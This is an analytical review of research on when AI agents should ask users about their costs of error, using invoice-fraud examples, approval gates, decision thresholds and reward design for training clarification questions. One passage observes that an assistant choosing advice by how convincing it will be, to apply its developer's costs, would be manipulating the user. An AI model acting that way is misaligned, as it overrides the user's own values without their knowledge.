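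When models were free to ask questions, they did not time them well. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of them, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three and may behave differently.

### Several agents and one person

If Ana has one agent paying invoices, another booking travel and a third ordering supplies, their questions compete for her attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can either search the records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per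 period. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all have costs.

In the model, having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask its question sooner. Suppose that each period of delay, each interruption and each answer costs 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time, and a single search has an even chance of finding the information. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, at an expected cost of 3.1, compared with 3.3 for asking first. If it also has one period of other work left, it should ask first, at an expected cost of 3.55, compared with 3.60 for searching first, because it can work while it waits for an answer but not while it searches. Asking first raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75% but is still the better choice for the busy agent, so a low number of questions is not a reliable sign of a well-designed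 assistant.

Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so an agent that looks only at its own task can't work it out. In one example, task A is urgent, but the information it needs is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and the information it needs is probably not there. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search the records, because a successful search would free the person for the third task.

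Wang and colleagues propose a central policy that calculates the best plan for each task alone and for each pair of tasks sharing one person. The extra cost of sharing shows how much one task's question adds to the cost of the other, and the policy adds up these extra costs before choosing what to ask. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cut the average cost by 18% compared with always asking the most urgent question, 29% compared with searching once and then asking, and 31% compared with asking in random order. Its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible.

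How much the policy saves depends on how often the person is available to answer. In another test, language model agents chose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date, and a script played the person. The policy saved nothing compared with always asking when the script was always available and searches were expensive, but it saved 11 to 27% when the script was available a quarter of the time.

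One answer about costs of error may also serve several tasks, which would reduce the number of questions further. The model leaves this out because each of its questions settles only one task. For example, the agent that pays Ana's invoices and the one that orders her supplies might both need to know how badly a delay would hurt her business. With a shared record of her answers, they could ask her once, provided that her costs are similar in both cases.

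### Acting or advising without the answer

Acting on a guess and repairing the result later can remove the need for a reply, but this is another option that Wang and colleagues' agents don't have. Suppose the invoice with a 20% fraud risk isn't due for three days. The assistant schedules the payment for the third day and tells the user, "This invoice has a one in five chance of being fraudulent. I'll pay it on Thursday unless you stop me." A user like Ben can ignore the message, while a user like Ana cancels the payment.

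If 30% of users are like Ana and everyone reads the message, this works as well as a direct question, but only that 30% have to reply. Paying is also the safer default on average for users who miss the message, because a user like Ben would lose his delivery if the assistant waited for his reply before paying.

Whether an action is reversible therefore depends partly on the person. The assistant can release a held payment at any time, but that won't help Ben once the supplier has given his delivery slot to someone else.

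Many coding agents already use reversibility to decide which actions to refer to the user. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by whether the user can undo them and how much damage they could do. The gate blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the safest and refers the rest to the user. Practitioners seem to make similar distinctions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other permissions, and 69.2% were less willing to let it delete them.

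Another approach is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes can do little harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84%, but notes that it works only if someone has set the boundaries correctly. Sandboxing also suits software work better than payments, since an agent can't pay a real supplier from inside a closed environment.

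These methods reduce requests by applying someone else's view of which errors are serious. A gate that treats every delay as harmless and every payment as dangerous would suit Ana and hurt Ben. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that commercial products often let users choose only between approving each action themselves and leaving the decision to an automated reviewer over which they may have little or no control.

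An assistant that only advises can explain how the choice depends on the user's costs, without asking what those costs are. At a fraud risk of 0.2, it could say, "Hold this payment unless a delay would be more than a quarter as bad for you as paying a fraudster." Ana holds the payment because a delay is a twentieth as bad for her, while Ben pays because a delay is six times as bad for him. Neither has to reply, and the assistant learns nothing private about them.

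In Park and colleagues' model, when the assistant gives extra weight to the users with the worst results, its best output can mix the tastes of both groups, like an itinerary with some museums and some restaurants. An assistant can cover both cases this way when it gives advice, though not when it decides whether to hold a payment.

With conditional advice, readers still have to weigh the costs themselves, and researchers do not seem to have tested whether people apply such conditions correctly. The fraction is also only as accurate as the risk estimate behind it. Three uncertain costs could produce eight cases, so the assistant would do better to state one condition, for the cost most likely to change the decision, and use its best guess for the others.

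## Who should weigh the two errors: the user, the assistant or someone else?

The main alternative to asking Ana about her costs is to report the probability of fraud and let her weigh the two errors herself. Only an assistant that advises can do this, because one that acts has to weigh the errors itself, using somebody's costs.

### What a probability demands of the user

To use the figure, Ana has to turn her costs into a threshold and compare the figure with it. If she just thinks of 20% as a low risk, she will pay, even though holding the payment is better given her costs.

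*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model to work out when it is better for users to apply their own costs of error. If they can do so without effort, and some assumptions about how AI models learn hold, an AI model trained only to estimate probabilities serves every user at least as well as one trained with particular costs built in.

Building one set of costs into a model can blur distinctions that matter to other users. Suppose one model gives half of all invoices a fraud probability of 0.05 and the other half 0.35. A second model, trained with somebody's costs, separates them only into 0.18 and 0.22. If a wrongly held payment costs a user 1 and a missed fraud costs her 3, her threshold for holding an invoice is 0.25. With the first model she holds the riskier half, at an average cost of 0.4 per invoice. With the second she holds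 nothing, at an average cost of 0.6, and changing her threshold can't recover the lost distinction.

Gans reaches the opposite conclusion when using a probability takes enough effort. A cruder output is better if the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses. If a precise probability improves Ana's decisions by 10 on average, but takes extra attention worth 15 to her, she is better off following a recommendation. She might also ignore a demanding tool. Gans cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which many radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, even though they knew the AI's probabilities were well calibrated.

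Gans suggests that a designer can keep the accurate probabilities and spare users the effort by showing risk bands or an explicit recommendation. A recommendation still depends on how someone weighs the two errors, but Ana would have to state her weighting only once.

### Whether to train a model on the costs

A developer could also weigh the two errors during training, for example by penalising misses 99 times as heavily as false alarms if a miss is 99 times as bad. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared this common practice with training a model on an ordinary loss, which ignores how bad each error is, and then adjusting its probabilities. They trained models to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and objects in small photographs, each time giving one class 99 times the weight of any other.

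The table shows averages over five training runs. Loss is the weighted penalty, so lower is better, and utility is the score for the final classifications, so higher is better.

| Class given extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
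| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat (10 classes of photograph) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (100 classes) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

For pneumonia, applying the weights after training gave a 7% lower weighted loss and a 6% higher utility than training on the weighted loss itself. The gains in utility were smaller for the other diseases, and two showed none. The weights still mattered, because ignoring them altogether gave a higher weighted loss than training with them.

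Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that a loss rewards, which are choosing the right output and learning to tell cases apart. Weighting gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. With a weight of 99 to 1, the best output for a patient whose true probability of pneumonia is q is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

Under weighted training, with weights of 1.98 and 0.02, a patient with a probability of 0.3 gets an output of 0.977, and one with a probability of 0.7 gets 0.996. Because these outputs are so close, learning to tell the two kinds of patient apart does little to reduce the loss. If half the patients are of each kind, it lowers the average loss by only 0.003, compared with 0.082 under ordinary training.

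This explanation is less certain than the result. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and many of the true probabilities may be extreme because pneumonia appears in only 0.3% of their training images. Gans's theorem does not settle the question either, because for this kind of loss with two classes, its main condition holds only if neither weight is above 1. The heavier weight in the photograph experiments was well above 1.

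The experiments support applying costs after estimating probabilities, as Elkan recommended, but they don't settle whose costs to use. Autor and colleagues note that a diagnostic system could reflect the preferences of the doctors who use it, the hospital that buys it or the software company that builds it. The experiments also don't show that putting Ana's ratio in a prompt harms a language model, because a prompt doesn't retrain the model.

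### Advice fitted to the person

Good probabilities are of little use if people reject good advice and accept bad advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) presents TeamRules, a program designed to address this problem. The program learns where a particular expert makes mistakes and how readily that expert accepts advice. It contradicts the expert only when the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm, including the time the disagreement takes.

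In one test, a missed case of heart disease counted three times as much as a false alarm. The researchers simulated an expert who was 95% accurate on older patients and on patients without the disease, but only 60% accurate on younger patients who had it. TeamRules reduced the average loss per patient by 0.122 compared with the expert alone, while a conventional advisor that always gave its opinion reduced it by 0.002. The expert missed 70% fewer cases of the disease with TeamRules and 26% fewer with the conventional advisor.

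TeamRules also caused false alarms, so the expert made 18% more errors in total. Only 35% of the advice that contradicted the expert was correct. Such advice can still be worthwhile if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, because it then breaks even when 25% of it is correct. Among older patients, 15% of this advice was correct, and it did slightly more harm than good.

TeamRules takes the costs of error into account during training, an approach that Autor and colleagues found could backfire. But they assumed that software would apply the costs correctly after training, whereas TeamRules advises a person who may ignore the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues did not test an advisor that only reported calibrated probabilities, and such an advisor might have done as well as TeamRules.

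The program learns how the expert behaves, but it takes the costs of error from whoever sets it up rather than asking what the expert values. It also chooses advice partly by how convincing the expert will find it. A hospital that wants fewer missed cases may welcome that, but an assistant that used the same method to apply its developer's costs of error to Ana's invoices would be manipulating her.

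### Advice can replace further checks

Advice can also affect how much people find out for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who receives AI advice, decides how much more information to gather at a cost, and then acts. In this model, advice can lower the average quality of the final decisions when there are three possibilities, but never when there are only two, such as a genuine or a fraudulent invoice.

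In their example, 30% of patients have a low-risk condition that treatment improves slightly, with a benefit of 1. Another 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful, with a benefit of −3, and 10% have a severe condition that treatment improves by 3. Without AI, the doctor investigates and achieves an average benefit of 0.364, using effort valued at 0.244. An AI then identifies every severe case. The doctor treats those patients and stops investigating the others, so the low-risk patients go untreated. The average benefit falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. The doctor is still better off, because the benefit minus the effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

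Unequal stakes can cause a similar problem when the task is to sort cases into categories. Under a standard measure of the effort attention takes, advice can't make decisions worse if all categories are equally important. But in an example with three important categories and one routine one, advice drew attention towards the routine category and lowered the quality of decisions by 0.6%.

In the model, people draw the right conclusions from advice, so these losses don't come from misunderstanding. Chen and colleagues show that making advice easier to interpret can make decisions worse, because the person stops investigating sooner. The simple interfaces that Gans recommends carry this risk. A genuine invoice can still contain a mistake, such as a wrong amount, and Ana might stop checking for mistakes once the assistant tells her that fraud is unlikely.

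### Errors that fall on other people

The doctor in that example saves effort but leaves the patients worse off. Ana could likewise leave out the effects of her errors on others when she states her costs. Her cost of 100 for a wrongly held payment covers only what the delay costs her. If waiting costs her supplier another 900, a false positive costs 1,000 in total, and the threshold for holding the payment rises from 0.048 to 0.333. At a fraud probability of 0.2, the assistant should hold the payment if only Ana's costs count, but make it if the supplier's count equally.

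Other people may also bear the cost of a false negative. If Ana's bank would refund all but 200 of her loss from a fraud, her own threshold would be 0.333 and she would prefer to pay, even though the bank would bear most of the risk.

An assistant could add other people's costs to the user's before it calculates the threshold. It would need the user's costs as amounts, since a ratio of 20 can't be added to a supplier's loss of 900. Somebody would also have to estimate that loss, and both Ana and the supplier have reasons to misstate it.

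*Ethical risk for AI* (2025) gives a philosophical reason to limit how far an assistant defers to its user. Someone who makes decisions about an AI system can wrong the people who depend on those decisions by neglecting a responsibility towards them. Ana's supplier depends on her decisions in this way if her settings determine when it gets paid.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two ways to design an agent's attitude to risk. A proxy agent copies the user's attitude, while an off-the-shelf tool has one that the developer sets or tightly limits. They compare these designs with human representatives, such as a personal assistant, who largely follows the client's wishes, and a lawyer, who also has to follow professional rules. They warn that an agent matched to a reckless user may endanger others and may leave nobody accountable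 for the harm.

Attitudes to risk can matter even when people agree about costs and probabilities. Suppose a user would rather lose 50 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing 4,000, although the average loss from taking the chance is 40. That preference is understandable for a single decision, but if a company's assistants make the same choice 100,000 times, they lose 5 million, when taking the chance each time would have lost about 4 million.

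Whether assistants should be cautious depends on whether they act for each user separately or for everyone together. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the uncertainty over whom an artificial agent decides for. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) raises the same issue for self-driving cars. A designer who thinks about one passenger takes the other cars' behaviour as fixed, while a designer who thinks about all the cars can look for the driving styles that are safest for everyone.

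Sometimes the user clearly should not decide. If Ana pays invoices as an employee, the money at risk is her employer's, and the employer can reasonably set the threshold. A clinic's policy or a law might require a follow-up test above a certain level of risk. The assistant should then tell the user about the rule instead of asking a question whose answer it can't use.

An institution can also set limits and let users choose within them. Suppose a payment service caps the threshold at 0.5, while Ben's is 0.857. At a fraud probability of 0.6, the service would hold his payment at an expected cost to him of 1,200, compared with 300 for making it. The limit raises Ben's expected cost by 900, which is hard to justify unless it protects someone else or protects him from a mistake about his own costs.

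### The case for a fixed threshold

Some people would go further and apply one threshold to everybody, even when the errors affect only the user. One reason is consistency, since a patient's diagnosis should not depend on which doctor is on duty. *Roy Models* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides, describes large and persistent differences between physicians in how they diagnose. A fixed threshold would remove some of that variation, but not the differences in diagnostic skill, which are the subject of the research in the slides. Asking patients about their costs of error can also be consistent, because every doctor can apply the same formula to the patient's answer, and the results would then vary with what patients value instead of with who treats them.

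Equal treatment is a stronger argument when users compete for something scarce. If a clinic has ten urgent appointments and patients' stated ratios determine who gets them, patients who exaggerate will take appointments from those who answer honestly. The clinic should set that threshold itself. Ana and Ben don't compete, since holding her payment takes nothing from him. Giving them the same threshold would not treat them equally in practice, because it can harm one of them far more than the other.

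A fixed threshold also makes it easier to hold someone accountable. The company that chose it has to defend it, and an auditor can check whether the system followed it. If users set their own thresholds, the company could blame them for every bad result. A record of the user's answer, the estimated risk and the resulting threshold would let an auditor check each decision. But a recorded answer doesn't prove that the user understood the question, so the company should remain responsible for the risk estimate, the wording of the question and any limits on the answer, even if the user is responsible for the ratio.

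Defaults can protect people who are tired or under pressure. A fraudster who has persuaded Ana that an invoice is urgent may also persuade her to tell the assistant that delays are intolerable. Users also pay less attention as requests pile up, as the tests of coding agents showed. These are good reasons not to ask in the middle of a suspicious transaction, but the assistant can still ask earlier, when nobody is pressing her to pay. It could then keep using that answer until she confirms a riskier one outside the transaction. The delay would do her some harm if her circumstances had changed, so this rule suits Ana better than Ben.

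Some users would rather not decide, as some patients prefer to leave a treatment choice to their doctor. Pressing them to say how much worse one error is than the other would override that choice, and an unstable answer may be no better than a default. But someone who delegates one decision hasn't necessarily agreed to whatever threshold the developer chooses. The assistant can say which error it will lean towards and let the user change that later. The developer also has a reason to choose a default that holds too few payments if customers complain to it about held payments but blame fraudsters for fraud.

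## How could a model be trained to ask about costs of error?

Ordinary training does little to encourage chatbots to ask questions. Developers commonly fine-tune them on people's ratings of single replies, and a rater who sees only one reply may prefer a wrong or rambling answer to a question that would lead to a better answer a turn later. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, 2024) suggested that this is why GPT-4 tended to answer vague requests directly or hedge by covering many possibilities. They found that more than 23% of a sample of 600 real requests to chatbots lacked something essential to a good answer.

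To ask a user about their costs of error at the right moment, a model has to notice when it doesn't know a cost, judge whether that cost could change its action, ask a question the user can answer, and use the reply. Researchers have made progress on each of these four skills, but none seems to have trained them all together for costs of error.

### Noticing that a cost is missing

The most direct evidence comes from Yamin and colleagues, whose *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* is the source of the earlier example of the student who may drop out. They wrote short descriptions of ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. They combined each case with each of five pairs of costs, which set the action threshold at 0.091, 0.167, 0.5, 0.833 or 0.909.

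They also presented every decision in eight ways, which formed four pairs:

- paying for an intervention, or for insurance
- placing a bet, or buying a contract that pays out if the event happens
- taking a certain fee or sale price now, or waiting for a larger one that may never come (two versions)
- comparing only the relative size of the two errors, or of the rewards for being right

The six models were small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, and an organisation could run them on its own hardware. Each model first gave a probability from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, it received the same evidence with the costs of error and gave a probability and a decision.

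When the untrained models had to answer without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. The costs also shifted these probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. In an assistant, this shift could be as harmful as ignoring the costs. If Ana says that fraud would be 20 times as bad as a delay, the assistant should change her threshold but not its estimate of the risk that this invoice is fraudulent.

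Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on example replies that paired the model's own earlier probability with the action that had the lower expected cost at that probability. The models could therefore learn the decision rule without learning new predictions about students or loans. Some versions gave only the answer, while others wrote out the calculation first.

The versions that wrote out the calculation made the most coherent decisions, with three of the six models misapplying the costs in fewer than 2% of cases presented in a familiar way. The answer-only versions did nearly as well on five subjects absent from training as on familiar ones. The models had much more trouble with new payoff structures. When training left out a whole pair, such as the bet and the contract, the answer-only versions still made errors in 16 to 43% of those cases. Three of the models that wrote out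 the calculation did worse on those cases than they had before training. Ana is unlikely to describe her costs in any of these eight forms. She might say, "That supplier will drop me if I'm late again," and a model trained on a few templates may not be able to use that information.

In the experiment on missing costs, half of the problems were complete. In the other half, irrelevant text replaced one or both costs. The table counts a reply as right overall if it correctly identified what, if anything, was missing and, for complete problems, also chose the action that fitted the model's stated probability.

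| | Correctly said what was missing, if anything | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answer only | 11–43% | 30% at most |
| Untrained, with reasoning or a worked example | 87% at most | About 70% at best |
| Fine-tuned, answer only | 85–99.7% | 78–94% |
| Two fine-tuned models together | 85–99.7% | 88–99% for five of the six models |

A model that always said "nothing is missing" would have been right about half the problems. The untrained models that answered without reasoning all scored lower, so they must have failed on some complete problems too, by reporting gaps that did not exist or by leaving out part of the reply. An assistant that reported such gaps would ask Ana for costs she had already given.

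The last row of the table describes a method that splits the work between two models. Models trained both to spot missing costs and to choose an action became good at the first task but chose the wrong action in 12 to 27% of complete problems. Yamin and colleagues therefore used one model to check whether each problem was complete and passed the complete ones to a second model trained only to decide. The second model's error rate was 2 to 18%. Where the costs are given as plain numbers, ordinary software could replace the second model and apply the threshold formula without error.

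### From naming a cost to asking for it

When a cost is missing, these models identify it but do not try to obtain it, a step Yamin and colleagues leave to future work. That step looks small, since a template could turn "the cost of a false negative is missing" into "How bad would it be for you if I paid a fraudulent invoice?"

The larger problem is that the training teaches models to withhold a decision whatever the probability. According to the study's appendix, when a cost is missing "no action is justified at any belief". That is true if the missing cost could be anything at all, but an assistant usually has some idea of its size. Suppose it knows that a wrongly held payment would cost Ana 100, and does not know how bad a fraud would be. Paying is the better action unless a fraud would cost her more than

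100 × (1 − p) / p

At a fraud probability of 0.01, this is 9,900. If the invoice is for 1,500, fraud is very unlikely to cost her that much, so the assistant should pay without asking. At a probability of 0.2, it is only 400, and her answer could easily change the action. A model trained on the study's examples would stop in both cases. If a template turned every stop into a question, Ana would get many needless questions.

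One remedy would be to add problems in which a cost is missing but every plausible value leads to the same action. The correct reply would name the missing cost, say what the model assumed about it, and act. Software could produce these examples by applying the formula to both ends of a plausible range, but somebody would have to choose the range. If the range is too narrow, the model will apply a default without telling anyone, and if the range is too wide, the model will ask too many questions. For the remaining problems, where the answer could change the action, the value-of-information calculation that Dong and colleagues adapted to language models could label which questions are worth the burden of asking.

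### Training models to ask better questions

Work on how models should question people began with prompts. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), a model interviewed people for five minutes and then predicted their judgements, such as which articles they would like or when stealing bread is acceptable. This method, called GATE, predicted judgements at least as well as using instructions or labelled examples from the same people, who reported that the interviews took less effort. Its stated aim is to understand people well while requiring little effort from them. But every interview had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show when a model should stop asking questions.

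*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to ask users questions. A stronger model was shown a fictional person's profile and wrote an ideal reply to a request from that person. The model in training could not see the profile and had to question the person, who was played by another model. From ten such conversations, the researchers kept the one that made the ideal reply most probable and trained the model on it. After two rounds of this, a judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

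Two of their side experiments point to problems that could also arise in training a model to ask about costs of error. When they trained the model on the questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and only kept asking. When a different model played the user, the best results fell to 65% and 62%, so some of what the trained model had learned was specific to questioning the original simulated user.

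*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by simulating the next few turns after each possible reply and scoring the result for task success and engagement, with a deduction for length. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. This is much better evidence than simulations alone. However, the training also led the model to ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

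A more recent method rewards a question for the information it brings in. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer service agents. The reward is

(log-probability of the user's true goal after the answer) − (log-probability of that goal before the question)

with both terms averaged over the length of the goal. Asking nothing leaves the probability unchanged and earns zero. A useless question can earn less than zero, because irrelevant text can make the true goal harder to predict.

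The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task instead of 4.2. Across five agents, the average success rate was 27.3% with its help and 23.6% with no questions. Deng and colleagues also tried a reward based on an AI judge's assessment of each question. On airline tasks, which were absent from training, this version lowered success to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% without questions, so the judge evidently rated some questions highly that didn't help.

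Another risk is that the model's own changes during training affect the reward. Deng and colleagues measure the probabilities with the same model they are training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a fixed copy instead, so the reward cannot drift. *IntentRL* (2026) adds penalties for questions that repeat earlier ones, stray from the subject or restate the request.

But information gain is the wrong thing to reward when training a model to ask about costs of error. As the payment example showed, a user's answer can be just as informative when it can't change what the model does, so a model rewarded for information gain would also ask about clearly safe invoices.

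### Putting a price on questions

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score, can include a charge for each question. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, score each conversation as

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt tells the model the values of α and β, which vary during training, so one model can learn to suit people who mind questions and people who mind long answers. The table shows how often models asked about a set of factual questions, many of them ambiguous.

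| Charge per question (α) | Gemma 2 9B, trained | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 24% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 34% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 22% |

As the charge for asking rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, while Gemini 3 Flash asked less often. The small trained model cut back the most, and it also adjusted sensibly to charges it had not seen in training. But in cases where raising the charge from 0 to 20 should have changed whether it asked, it made the correct change only 45% of the time on these questions and 62% of the time on questions about financial documents.

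A developer who doesn't know how heavily to penalize a model for each interruption may still know how many questions are tolerable. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to stay within a limit on the average number of questions per task. After each batch of attempts, the training program raises the penalty per question if the model's average was above the limit and lowers it if the average was below. For example, if the model averages 0.95 questions and the limit is 0.75, the penalty rises by 0.02. The program finds the penalty that fits the limit, so the developer doesn't have to guess it.

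The original model asked 0.86 questions per task, and its programs passed 69% of the tests. With a budget of 0.75 questions per task, models from two training runs asked 0.72 and 0.78 questions and passed about 75% and 76%. A budget of 0.5 roughly halved the number of questions and left the pass rate about the same as before training, while budgets of 0.25 or less lowered it. Raising the budget above one question per task brought no further gain. Training improved both the model's programming and its questions, so some of the gain came from better programming.

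Rajput and Vogelstein count each separate question within a message, because a model penalized per message could pack five questions into one. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) count each question as one unit, then add up to one unit for reading effort and up to one if the assistant could have found the answer itself or did not need it. When people saw a difference in effort between two conversations with the same number of questions, this measure matched their judgment of which was more tiring 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare models, not to train them, but it could also serve as the penalty for asking questions in training. They note that users differ in how much they value their attention relative to success, and that nobody knows this trade-off in advance.

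All these methods penalize a failure by the same amount, whoever it affects. A wrong answer about a football result loses as many points as a wrong answer about a tax deadline, and paying a fraudulent invoice would count the same as delaying a genuine one.

### Training with stated error costs

Training a model to use a person's costs is hard even when the costs are in the prompt. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) studied this with factual questions and the model Qwen3-14B. The prompt states a threshold τ. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ, and an abstention 0. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with every score multiplied by 1 − τ.

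The researchers compared two approaches. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain. In the second, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate checker to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Software then showed the answer only if that probability was above τ. The table gives averages on 2,000 trivia questions at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning.

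| | Average score | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79% | 43% |
| Best of four kinds of reinforcement learning | 0.009 | 28% | 22% |
| Original model's own confidence, calibrated, with an external threshold | 0.024 | 20% | 23% |
| Trained checker, with an external threshold | 0.042 | 31% | 14.5% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – |

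Reinforcement learning removed most of the original model's losses, mainly by making it answer less. But it did not make the model much more sensitive to the threshold. When the threshold τ rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions answered fell by only about 2 percentage points, about the same as in a version whose reward ignored the stated threshold. Results also varied so much between training runs that Terven and colleagues could not establish a benefit from any of the changes they tried. They trained on only 504 questions, so a larger effort might succeed.

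The checker did better, which supports keeping the comparison with the threshold outside the model. However, it did not transfer well to a different set of questions, where it scored −0.012, slightly worse than never answering.

Training a model to use the threshold is hard partly because the program samples several replies to the same question and favours those that score above the others. If all eight replies are answers, a correct one always scores exactly 1 more than a wrong one, because (1 − τ) − (−τ) = 1. The threshold τ cancels out, so the model learns nothing about it. The model can learn what the threshold means only from groups in which some replies are answers and others are abstentions.

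The same thing can happen with a penalty for questions. If the model asks Ana one question in every attempt, the penalty cancels out, and if it never asks, training can't measure what a question would have gained. Training should therefore start from a model that sometimes asks, or force some attempts to include a question and others to omit it.

### A reward that joins the pieces

A reward for asking about costs could combine the charge per question with the costs of a particular person:

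reward = −(cost of the error, if there was one) − b × (number of questions)

Here b is the burden of one question, in the same units as the costs. Training would repeat four steps:

1. Software picks an old invoice that later proved genuine or fraudulent, and a simulated user with fixed costs of error, such as Ana's or Ben's.
2. The model sees the invoice but usually not the costs. It can hold the payment, make it or ask a question.
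3. If the model asks, the simulated user answers according to their costs, and the model then decides or asks again.
4. Software checks what the invoice proved to be, and deducts the user's true cost of any error and the charge for questions.

In some rounds the prompt should already state the costs, so that asking for them again only loses points.

No experiment has yet tested this reward, but the earlier figures show which behaviour it would favour. Suppose 90 invoices each have a fraud probability of 0.02 and ten each have a probability of 0.2. Each invoice belongs to a different user, 30% of users are like Ana and the rest are like Ben, and b is 5. The table gives the expected total cost of each policy, and the policy with the lowest total earns the highest reward.

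| Policy | 90 low-risk invoices | 10 riskier invoices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask, always pay | 1,710 | 1,900 | 3,610 |
| Always ask, and use the answer | 2,160 | 990 | 3,150 |
| Ask about the riskier invoices, and use the answer | 1,710 | 990 | 2,700 |
| Ask about the riskier invoices, but always pay | 1,710 | 1,950 | 3,660 |

The best policy asks only when the answer could change the action. A model that asks and then ignores the reply does worse than one that never asks. The reward therefore covers all four skills without anyone labeling which questions are good.

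A single outcome is a noisy guide to whether a decision was right, though. For a user like Ana, holding an invoice is right when the probability of fraud is 0.2, but four out of five such invoices are genuine, and holding those is a mistake in hindsight. Berant and colleagues handled a similar problem with lucky guesses by averaging the score of each sequence of actions over many attempts. Repeated attempts at one old invoice would not help, because its outcome never changes. A developer could instead train on many similar invoices, or replace the actual outcome with a calibrated probability of fraud and deduct the expected cost. The second option needs less data, but any error in that probability becomes an error in the reward.

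### How the reward could fail

The model may learn to ask every time. If b were zero, the model would lose nothing by asking about low-risk invoices, so training would not discourage those questions. The model could also learn to ask every time if the training cases rarely included a clear one. Every task that Rajput and Vogelstein used had a defect in its instructions, so their results can't show whether the model would refrain from asking when instructions are clear. For payments, the developer should include many invoices that are plainly safe or plainly fraudulent, where no plausible costs of error would change the action.

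The model may also learn never to ask. If the fraud probability is 0.2, a penalty of 100 for asking would teach it this, because the answer is worth only 96. Training on simulated users who all have similar costs of error would have the same effect, since their answers would rarely change the model's decision. If the developer has to guess how much users differ, it is again safer to assume a wide range.

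A standard technical step could have the same effect. Many training programs, including the one that Deng and colleagues use, divide the differences between attempts by their spread, so that every group of attempts counts about equally. Suppose that, for an invoice with a fraud probability of 0.2, half the attempts ask about costs and half pay without asking. For a user like Ana, the expected cost is 85 if the model asks and 400 if it pays. For a user like Ben, it is 105 if the model asks and 100 if it pays. After the division, asking scores +1 with Ana and −1 with Ben. Because 70% of users are like Ben, the average score for asking is −0.4 and the model learns not to ask, although asking would save an average of 91 per invoice. Leaving out the division, as Terven and colleagues do, avoids this, as does giving each attempt in the group a different simulated user.

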